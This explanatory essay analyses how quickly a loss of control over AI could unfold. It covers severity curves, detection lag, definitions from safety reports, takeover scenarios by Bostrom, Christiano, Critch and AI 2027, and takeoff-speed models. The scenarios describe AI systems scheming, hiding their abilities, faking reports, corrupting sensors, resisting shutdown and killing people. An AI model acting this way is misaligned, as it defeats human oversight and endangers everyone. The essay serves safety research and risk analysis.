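# How quickly a loss of control over AI systems would unfold

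## What does it mean for a failure of AI systems to be abrupt?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably correct, stop or replace an AI system they are responsible for. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would one day take control from people. Within ten years Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* recounts both warnings in its September 2026 coverage of the current dispute.

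Experts disagree widely about how likely such a state is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a synthesis of research by over 100 experts, judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious weaknesses.

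*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers picture loss of control as a powerful system with the wrong goals suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory. Others picture a society that depends on AI a little more each year until it can no longer do without it. The two are usually called "abrupt" and "gradual", but each word has several meanings.

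### The severity curve

We can plot a failure's severity against time. Severity, S(t), is the total harm the failure has done by time t, so the curve never falls.

Onset is the moment a system first departs from what its operators want, whether or not anyone notices. S may still be zero at that moment. Detection comes when someone responsible learns of the failure; the time from onset to detection is the detection lag, D. Containment comes when people stop the harm from growing; the time from detection to containment is the response time, R. Some failures also have a point of no return, after which no available human action can restore control. This point can come before detection, in which case people learn of the failure too late to recover.

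Containment stops the harm from growing, but it doesn't undo the harm or necessarily remove its cause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which cuts a system off from the computers, networks and power it runs on, from the later steps of neutralising the threat and recovering from the damage. A contained system may survive as a dormant copy on other machines. If people lift the containment measures before they have dealt with that copy, the harm can start to grow again.

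### Two invented cases

In the first invented case, a company uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) to maintain its servers. On day 0, the agent tries to save storage space and, in one second, corrupts every backup and the setting that produces new ones. For 190 days, nobody needs a backup and nobody notices the damage. Then the main disks fail, and the company loses all its records within minutes.

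In the second, a regional ambulance service hands its dispatching to an AI system, which does the job well. Experienced dispatchers retire, the service stops training new ones, and by about the fifth year no shift can run dispatch by hand. In the eighth year, on the night of a severe flood, a software fault takes the system down for 36 hours. Most of the deaths that follow occur in the first six hours.

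| | Corrupted backups (invented) | Lost dispatching skill (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Day 0 | Year 8, first minute of the outage |
| Detection | Day 190 | The same minute |
| Most of the harm arrives | Within minutes, on day 190 | Within six hours |
| The weakness behind it dates from | Day 0 | About year 5 |
| What would have kept severity low | One test of the backups before day 190 | A trained crew on every shift |

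Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a loss. In the method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, a hazard is a state inside a system that can lead to a loss, and a loss is a real-world outcome that people want to prevent. The backup agent finished its work in a second, so the company had a hazard from day 0, but severity stayed at zero until the loss on day 190.

In the ambulance case, by contrast, onset, detection and the first harm fall in the same minute, so an incident log would record a sudden accident. But the log would leave out what happened in the years before the fault, which determined how many people died. By the definition given at the start, the service had lost control by year five because it could no longer replace the system, even though the system was then doing exactly what everyone wanted. The company with the ruined backups could not get its records back, but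 it arguably never lost control of its agent, because it could have switched the agent off on any day.

Real cases of slow loss of control would be hard to date. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that loss of control can be "a creeping problem", in which nobody can identify the moment control was lost, least of all in advance. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 14 expert interviews, describes one way this could happen: as agents prove useful, operators check their output less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

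### Three speeds

People who call a scenario fast or slow may mean any of three speeds. The first is the speed of AI progress during takeoff, the period in which AI capability rises from roughly human level to far above it. A fast takeoff is a short one. The second is how quickly people lose control, going from being able to correct, stop or replace a system to being unable to. The third is how quickly the harm grows, which is the steepness of the severity curve.

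In principle, the speeds of capability growth, loss of control and harm can vary independently. Capability could climb steadily for ten years, and operators could still lose control of a system in an afternoon. That system might then do nothing harmful for a year. Or capability could jump within months while governments and firms handed over decisions more slowly and the harm took a generation to build. Some of these combinations may be far more likely than others, but that is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

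Forecasts are another source of confusion. The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged companies to put more time into safeguards. He warned that otherwise a swarm of AI agents could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months. This is an estimate of when such a swarm might exist, and it leaves open whether the takeover would last an hour or several months.

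Writers have several terms for the second speed. Barrett and colleagues find that writers contrast a "decisive" loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some trigger causes control to be lost. An accumulative loss can therefore also end quickly. Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction for losses that no AI system intends. At one end is the "cascade event", a feedback loop among AI systems that moves too fast for human oversight, much like a flash crash on a stock exchange; at the other is "slow capture", in which dependence on AI grows and human competence declines over years. Gruetzemacher also allows for a mixture, in which systems that society has come to rely on deeply begin to reinforce one another's behaviour at the speed of a cascade.

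Barrett and colleagues report a minority view that losing control of an AI system is itself a harm, whatever happens next. On that view, the ambulance service was already worse off in year five, and the severity curve should start to rise there. The more common view treats loss of control as a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm. This view is more useful for questions of speed because it separates two intervals that can differ by years.

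Two more terms describe extreme cases. A takeover occurs when AI systems with goals people do not share come to make the most important decisions. A decisive strategic advantage, a term Gruetzemacher takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is enough power to prevail over all opposition combined. Once a hostile system had this advantage, everyone else would be past the point of no return, possibly before the system had done any visible harm. Accounts of how a takeover might happen differ considerably on how long it would take.

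### Measuring abruptness

A failure of AI systems is abrupt if most of the harm occurs before the people responsible can respond, and gradual if the harm grows slowly enough for them to respond, whether or not they do.

To put this more exactly, let H be the time from onset until the harm would reach most of its final size if nobody intervened. Let R be the shortest response time that the people responsible could manage. The failure is abrupt if

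H < D + R.

The condition "if nobody intervened" is needed because every contained failure does all of its actual harm before it is contained. If we measured abruptness against actual harm, a small leak that someone plugs after a week would count as abrupt.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect D and R to matter so much. It argues that control requires a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, and that each part can fail by being late. Indicators can lag behind events, decision-makers can freeze, and interventions can arrive at the wrong time. Slow sensing lengthens D, and slow decision or intervention lengthens R. The paper lists both too little reaction time and a lack of force as ways to lose control.

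Whether a failure is abrupt therefore depends on its responders as well as on the failure itself. In the corrupted backups case, H is 190 days, but D is also 190 days because nobody tests the backups, so the failure is abrupt. If the company tested them monthly, D would be at most about 30 days and the repair might take a day, so the same one-second error would be a gradual failure with months to spare. In the ambulance case, H is about six hours and R is 36 hours, so the failure is abrupt. It would be gradual if a trained crew could take over within half an hour.

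Calendar time matters as well as the comparison between harm and response, because it affects which remedies could work. Suppose a faulty trading program would do most of its damage in 30 minutes and the firm needs an hour to stop it, while a campaign of AI-driven manipulation would do most of its damage in 18 months and the only legislature able to stop it needs three years. Both failures are abrupt, with the harm taking half as long as the response, but their remedies have little in common. The firm needs an automatic safeguard. Gruetzemacher cites two existing models, the rules that halt stock trading during a steep fall and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range, and warns that some losses of control could outpace human decision-making altogether. The legislature needs faster procedures, or needs to grant powers in advance.

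D and R can also change from one failure to the next. A warning shot is a limited failure that reveals a danger before a much larger failure happens. It shortens the next response only if people act on it. The break-in by OpenAI's systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 may prove to be a warning shot.

### Definitions and grades of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition than the one used so far. They say loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had "no clear path to regaining control" instead, and the glossary of the 2026 edition keeps that older wording. The older phrase left it unclear whether cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly counted, while the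 new one explicitly includes them.

Bengio and colleagues use a single threshold for loss of control, while Stix and colleagues distinguish degrees of it. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed those 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting any process it has already set off.

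| Grade | Harm | Containment | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Easy, at little or no cost | Below about $1.4 billion in damage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | Between the other two |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, notably human extinction | Impossible | Existential catastrophe |

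The lower boundary comes from a 2011 United States government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper. Their examples of deviation include a coding system that wiped a company's database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight are bounded loss of control and four are strict.

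The dollar figures make the scheme look more precise than it is. The scale is logarithmic. An event's score is 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. The bounded grade therefore covers a range in which the largest event does nearly 400,000 times the damage of the smallest. Stix and colleagues also used the same economic estimate for both axes, because the scenarios seldom gave enough detail to work out persistence separately. Every point on their chart thus has equal severity and persistence, so the chart cannot show how often severe failures are easy to stop.

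The two approaches differ most clearly on that kind of failure. If a system did $50 billion of damage in an hour and stopped for good when an operator pulled the plug, Bengio and colleagues would not count it as a loss of control, because regaining control was easy. The damage would put it well within the bounded grade, although that grade also requires containment to be difficult. A system that nobody could ever recall but that did almost no harm would meet the literal wording of Bengio and colleagues' definition, although they concentrate on severe scenarios. Its low level of harm would place it among the deviations. A loss of control that is "impossible" to reverse is also not equivalent to a "strict" one. Gruetzemacher, who adopts the 2026 wording, notes that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction.

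Neither scheme includes speed. Bengio and colleagues note that scenarios vary in how quickly they unfold, but their definition leaves this out. Persistence comes closest, since harm that is hard to interrupt takes a long time to respond to, but a bounded failure could do its damage in an hour or over a decade.

Both also lean towards fast failures. Bengio and colleagues discuss only active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human oversight. They treat the passive kind, in which people rely on AI too heavily to steer it, mostly under a different risk. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because its outcomes are too uncertain for their cost to be estimated. Uuk and colleagues also exclude passive loss of control from their review of the evidence. A count of scenarios or experiments drawn from these works will therefore contain few slow failures, however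 common such failures really are. The broader definition, which sets no minimum of harm or cost, does include the ambulance service case.

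## How do the proposed accounts of AI takeover differ on speed?

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so researchers who worry about one write scenarios, which are invented sequences of events, sometimes with dates. Few are meant as forecasts, but they are useful for questions of speed because the author has to decide what happens between the onset and the harm, and why nobody stops it.

### A single system that outgrows everyone

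Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) tells the classic story. In a world otherwise much like today's, one AI system becomes far better than people at every intellectual task. Its goal differs from the one its makers intended, either because they rewarded the wrong thing in training or because training left it with some arbitrary goal that happened to score well. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, which leaves no time to build a rival system or even to work out what is happening.

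Bostrom's sequence also includes a pause between the jump in capability and the harm. During this pause, the system prepares in secret and behaves well until it expects to win. Bostrom calls the switch from good behavior to open hostility the "treacherous turn". The jump might take days and the preparation much longer, and then most of the harm arrives at once. The point of no return comes when the system gains a decisive strategic advantage.

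### Christiano's slower worlds

Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), writes in *What failure looks like* (2019) that failure probably won't be a sudden takeover. He expects AI systems to be in use throughout the economy, the police and the armed forces before anything goes badly wrong, and he describes two ways such a world could fail.

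In Part I, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise someone's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. AI widens this gap between the measure and the real goal because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep the ones that improve the measure. Companies end up profiting by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while police forces suppress complaints. For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually that job becomes too complicated for them, and they hand it to AI systems that pursue measurable goals of their own.

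Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Part I is an early version of what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

Part II of Christiano's account is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence for its own purposes would score well because it would need good scores to be deployed. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. If it did produce them, they would be hard to weed out, since any test of good behaviour favours the systems best at appearing to behave well.

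For years these systems do useful work. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. Meanwhile they come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover from a correlated failure. Christiano thinks the break would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack:

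"A few automated systems go off the rails in response to some local shock."

When some AI systems fail during a shock, their failure makes the shock larger. That pushes more systems into conditions unlike anything in their training, and those systems fail too. Afterwards, people are left with influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of.

None of this requires a jump in capability. In an invented example, a society's ability to survive a mass failure of automation scores 100 in normal times and 70 in a crisis, while its exposure to such a failure starts at zero and rises by five points a year. A crisis in year 10 does no lasting damage, because exposure is only 50. By year 15 exposure is 75, above the crisis score of 70, and a crisis then makes the society collapse within days. Exposure grew no faster in year 15 than in any other year, and surviving the earlier crisis would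 have reassured people.

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, compares a takeover by many separate AI systems to a revolt or a coup. As long as a takeover would fail, each system does best by behaving, because the other systems would help people stop it. If most of the others were going to join in, joining would become the better choice. Both states can be stable, and a shock such as a war can shift the world from obedience to revolt. The easier it would be for AI systems to overpower people, the fewer of them it takes to start that shift. Christiano calls these conclusions speculative and puts their likelihood at "tens of percent".

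His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) comes closer to giving dates. "Outer" means the fault is in the objective people chose for training. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and military planning, and the early faults are easy to see. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine.

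People fix each of these faults with penalties for fraud, more cameras and audits of the auditors. The fixes work, but together they train the systems to make sure that nobody receives a report of trouble. Once the automated world has grown too complicated for people to follow, the surest way to do that is to take over the sensors. Machines destroy or corrupt these, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, without any of it appearing in a report.

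Christiano guesses that getting from a "kind-of-weird world" to the singularity, when AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow, would take between 3 and 30 years. He sets his story near the three-year end, which feels a bit fast to him, and says that a much slower course would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He also chose an unlikely combination of a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expects.

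### The same process at two speeds

Christiano published that story shortly after Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means there are many powerful AI systems, with no single one in charge. Critch tells essentially the same story at two speeds.

In the slow version, called the "production web", companies adopt software that can do a manager's job. Those that automate make deals faster, so the rest have to automate too or fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years most of them have no human workers. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and this leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies are working against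 them, the factories are too well defended, and too important to daily life, to shut down. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch varies the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up. He calls the process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the individual steps. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI might do little to slow it.

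The weak point is the link between competition and harm, because an automated company whose AI faithfully served its owners could trade just as fast as the others and pay the proceeds to people. The reply is that a company that reinvests everything will grow faster and eventually own most of the economy. How fast people lose out then depends on how much these payments slow a company's growth, and Critch gives no figure for that.

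In the fast version, the "flash economy", a company releases free software for automated bargaining on day 1. Other developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make contracts and spend money without human managers. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can reliably predict how companies and markets will behave, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. Within six months they start building fortified factories and mines, and they spend the rest of the year giving people free houses to win their support.

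At the start of the second year, the DAOs persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, with armed drones visiting some of the leaders. Three DAOs then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out.

At that growth rate, a single factory multiplying without limit would fill all the land on Earth in about two weeks, if each factory covered one hectare. In Critch's account the expansion takes months, so something must be slowing it down, presumably the supply of materials and energy. He takes no position on how fast events could go in reality.

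In his fastest story, the "flash war", two hostile countries build systems to detect an attack, one system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone without any AI takeover. In one version the weapons fire automatically. In another, people make the decision, but they have orders to retaliate with everything they have, so their involvement doesn't prevent the war.

### Control lost years before the killing

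AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, describes a very fast takeoff followed by a long delay before the harm. By March 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI systems that outperform the best human programmers. AI systems do most of the company's research from then until December. In September, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed. By December, OpenBrain has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

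Agent-4 is the first of OpenBrain's systems that is willing to scheme against the company. Earlier systems were misaligned too, but they weren't working against OpenBrain. Agent-4's goals are broadly to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down.

AI 2027 has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside oversight. In the "race" ending, it continues for fear of losing to China. According to the scenario's own summary, the AI then gains so much influence over the American government that a shutdown becomes very unlikely. It helps the country industrialise rapidly, and in doing so gets an army of robots built. Most people see nothing wrong, and their trust grows with each week that passes without incident.

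In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI decides in mid-2030 that people are in its way. It quietly spreads biological weapons through the major cities and, once almost everyone is infected, triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. *AI 2027* doesn't date the point of no return, but the order of events puts it before the robots are built, probably about two years before anyone dies.

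*My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the last step, arguing that the scenario gives extraordinary technology to only one side and that killing everyone with a disease would be far harder if people had equally advanced defences. Such defences could detect an outbreak sooner and contain it faster, shortening both D and R. But they would help only if people still controlled them. In the race ending, the AI has captured the institutions that would run them, so the objection is stronger against an attack in 2027 than against one in 2030.

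### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Onset | Point of no return | Time to full harm | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's single system | Training gives it the wrong goal | When it gains a decisive advantage | Days for the jump in capability, an unknown period of preparation, then a rapid strike | AI improving itself |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | No clear date | No clear date | Probably years; people may survive without control | How fast measured goals drift from what people value |
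| *What failure looks like*, Part II | In training, probably years before the break | The first crisis that society can't recover from | Years of useful service, then a rapid collapse | Growing dependence, then a shock |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | The early frauds and false reports | Undated; after people can no longer follow what the machines do | About 3 years in the story; 3 to 30 in Christiano's guess | How far automation outruns human understanding |
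| Critch's production web | As companies automate | When people can no longer shut the factories down | Several years, then a slow loss of resources | Competition between companies |
| Critch's flash economy | The first weeks | Around the start of year 2 | Probably within a few years | The same competition, run by software |
| AI 2027, race ending | September 2027 at the latest | Undated; before the robots are built | Just under 3 years, with most deaths within hours | Automated AI research and fear of China |

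A fast takeoff and a fast catastrophe don't always go together. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, capability grows smoothly but the collapse is sudden. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from outperforming programmers to outperforming everyone in nine months, but another two and a half years pass before the AI starts killing people.

Most of the slow scenarios also count as abrupt by the earlier definition, H < D + R. In the production web, H is several years, but people agree on the danger only when it is too late to stop the companies, so no response would be fast enough. In Christiano's 2021 story, the final breakdown never appears in reports, so D never ends. In the race ending of AI 2027, H is nearly three years, and most people learn of the failure on the day it kills them. Part I is the best candidate for a truly gradual failure, because many people sense early on that something is wrong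 and could still act.

The accounts also differ on how soon control is lost, and much of the difference depends on the AI systems' goals. A system that has to keep every camera feed and statistic looking good can't act against people until it can fake them all. A system that seeks influence, or only wants to maximise production, can act as soon as nobody can stop it. All else being equal, the further a system's goal is from anything people would approve of, the earlier the point of no return. Warnings should also be more common, because such a system has less reason to avoid accidents that people would notice.

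### What each kind of scenario has to assume

Every takeover scenario needs a reason why people don't stop it. In fast scenarios they have no time, but this assumes an AI system with an extraordinary ability to seize power. In slow scenarios the AI can be much weaker, because people hand it factories, weapons and authority over many years. These scenarios also need a reason why people keep doing so after things have started to go wrong.

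The single AI system in Bostrom's account starts with no factories or army, perhaps only the computers it runs on, so it has to gain everything else through persuasion, hacking or new technology. For it to take over, people need to make only one or two mistakes, such as building the system and failing to contain it. After that, commercial pressure and government policy hardly matter.

People disagree about whether any system could gain so much power starting from so little. One view is that beating the rest of the world takes a large share of its wealth, computing power or some other crucial resource, which a newly trained system wouldn't have. But people with no special abilities have sometimes gained enormous power from almost nothing. In 1920 Adolf Hitler controlled a negligible share of the world's resources, and twenty years later he ruled much of Europe. He did it by winning followers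 over many years, though, so his rise is only weak evidence that an AI system could do the same in days.

Christiano's 2021 story has the opposite difficulty, which is explaining why people don't stop the machines in time. The machines need relatively little extra ability, because they already run the factories, the drones and the data centres by the time they turn on people. But people have seen earlier faults, including the Ponzi scheme, the false accounts and the war game, and for a long time they could still shut everything down. Christiano says they don't because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, life keeps improving, and every fault so far has been fixed.

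The scenario depends on people being able to repair the faults for years, until the systems become too capable for the repairs to work. If no fixes worked, the accidents would get worse and people would probably stop deploying the systems, while fixes that worked completely would prevent the catastrophe.

There is a historical precedent for each side. After 1945, governments did not use nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons of war, even where that might have given them an advantage. But the world kept burning more fossil fuels long after the first good evidence of climate change. The bomb's effects were immediate and obvious, and retaliation would have fallen on whoever used it. The benefits of fossil fuels came at once, while the damage came decades later and was spread over everyone. The slow AI scenarios look more like fossil fuels for as long as the harm stays hidden or falls on other people,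 though a few deadly accidents traceable to particular companies would make them look more like the bomb.

AI 2027 doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it assumes both that AI research accelerates enormously within a year and that governments go on trusting the resulting AI for two more. Relying on two large assumptions instead of one counts against the scenario, but each can be weaker than it would have to be alone. People build robots for the AI, so it doesn't have to take over the world from a single data centre. The AI is also capable enough to avoid causing accidents, so the scenario doesn't require people to ignore decades of them.

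### What researchers thought in 2021

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, went to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, of whom 75 (56%) replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause.

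| Cause | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A superintelligent system, as in Bostrom's story | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | 18% |
| War or misuse of AI by people | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. They show what respondents thought would have caused a catastrophe if one had happened, not how likely a catastrophe is. Respondents also disagreed a lot about which scenario was the most likely, which the averages don't show.

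The three takeover stories together get about 50 points in the survey. Both parts of *What failure looks like* assume that capability grows without a sudden jump, and they account for 34 of those points, so about two-thirds of the probability goes to stories with a slow takeoff. But nearly two-thirds (32 points) goes to the superintelligent system and Part II, which both end with a sudden loss of control. Someone who cites the survey as evidence that researchers expect a slow failure is probably confusing a slow takeoff with a slow loss of control.

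The answers are more than five years old, and the scenarios reflect what people had written by then. A respondent who expected something like the race ending of AI 2027, where a leap in capability is followed by years of apparent calm, would have had to choose between "superintelligence" and "something else".

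## How fast could AI capability grow once AI does the research?

The fast takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on AI systems doing AI research, so that each improvement helps produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Using AI to improve AI doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. AI systems get better at research, but the research also gets harder, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. How long takeoff lasts depends largely on which happens faster.

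### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses this as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence requires. At first people supply all the effort. The system then supplies a growing share, and after a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, it supplies most of the effort.

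Suppose the effort put into improving an AI system grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling is quicker than the one before. If it rises, each doubling takes longer, even though the effort keeps growing.

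Nobody has a unit for either quantity, so the ratio alone isn't enough to make a forecast. But people who disagree about speed must also disagree about the ratio.

Bostrom's fast takeoff is over within days. He also has two slower classes, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists as moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Most of the recent estimates fall in his moderate class, including many that their authors call "slow" or "fast".

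### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) recounts a 2008 debate about takeoff between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention made the next one possible and the world changed over decades. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started counting.

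Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which counts against that forecast, though not against the idea that inventions build up gradually.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that the pace of research depends on who is doing it. For a long time the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 18 months. He asked whether that would still take 18 months if the engineers thought a million times faster than people, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds. Dividing 18 months by a million gives 47 seconds. As Alexander notes, limits other than thinking speed would surely keep the doubling time well above that, but the 18-month figure comes from human engineers and need not hold for others.

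Christiano took over the gradualist side with his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He agrees that AI research by AI leads to runaway growth. But he argues that before anyone has AI that is great at improving itself, someone will have AI that is mediocre at it, and that AI will already speed up progress. As with most inventions, a slightly worse version usually comes first because it is easier to build and still worth having.

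Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Suppose it grows by 20% a year from year 6 through year 9 and then by 100% in year 10. This takeoff is slow, because four years of 20% growth slightly more than double output. If growth instead stayed at 3% through year 9 and then rose to 100%, takeoff would be fast. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

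The test depends on the order of events, not their total duration. A "slow" takeoff by this standard could go from ordinary growth to a doubling every year in well under a decade, which Bostrom would call moderate.

Yudkowsky doubts that economic output would give the warning Christiano expects. Governments can delay a useful product for years, so self-driving cars might be ready long before most people can buy them. An AI system that planned to act against people might also hide its abilities, which would keep its effect on the economy small until it acted. In either case, capability could grow smoothly while output jumped suddenly.

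He also doubts that capability itself would grow smoothly. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to people, yet only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not engineering ability, so an easy route to technology could go unused for millions of years. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would take such a route as soon as they found it.

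That reply weakens the analogy, but Christiano's point about self-improvement is also incomplete. He says AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, but he doesn't say how long the transition would take, and it could be five years or five weeks.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) tried to estimate the length of takeoff, which he defines as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and would take less than a year of work. The definition therefore depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

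The model is based on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold, as spending rose and AI took over more of the research. Covering the gap would take nearly six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one.

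His own central estimate for takeoff was about three years. Assuming AI progress has no sudden jumps, he put the chance that takeoff would take less than one year at about 15%, and less than five years at about 60%. He expected the next step, from AI that matches professionals at everything to AI that far surpasses them, to take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

The other 40% went to takeoffs of more than five years, mainly because AI may be much better suited to some tasks than to others. It does well where training data is plentiful, where memory matters and where answers are easy to check. Those tasks could make up the first 20%, leaving much harder ones for the end.

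These forecasts date from early 2023, when Davidson thought AI couldn't readily do even 1% of cognitive tasks and considered human-level AI by 2030 unlikely. He warned that his probabilities could easily change. They also depend heavily on how much compute human-level AI needs. If it needs less, takeoff is significantly faster. But the model did counter the habit of treating continuous progress as slow, since progress can be continuous and still very fast.

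Davidson's estimates also bear on Christiano's test. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. World output was about $100 trillion at the time, so adding $3 trillion would fall far short of doubling it. If AI pursued the goals people intended, he expected its economic use to lag behind its capability by years, with about ten years between using AI for 20% of tasks and using it for more than 95%.

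| Author | What counts as takeoff | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Roughly human-level AI to AI far above it | Slow: decades or centuries; moderate: months or years; fast: minutes to days |
| Hanson | An economic transition like the Industrial Revolution | Decades or longer |
| Yudkowsky | Human-like AI to superintelligence | A few hours to a few years |
| Christiano | Growth in world output | Slow if a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling |
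| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI able to do 100% | About three years |

### When the loop accelerates

Davidson's model includes new chips and rising budgets, both of which take time. A software intelligence explosion would need neither, because AI systems would improve the algorithms, training methods and tools around AI models using the chips they already had. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats this as one of three feedback loops that could drive an explosion. It matters most for speed because it doesn't require building new factories.

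*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. This first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

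If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half. Each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the infinite series adds up to eight months. The research gets harder in both cases, but the doublings slow down only if each takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

A standard equation from the economics of growth makes this general. Let A be the level of AI software and E the research effort. Leaving out constants,

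dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l

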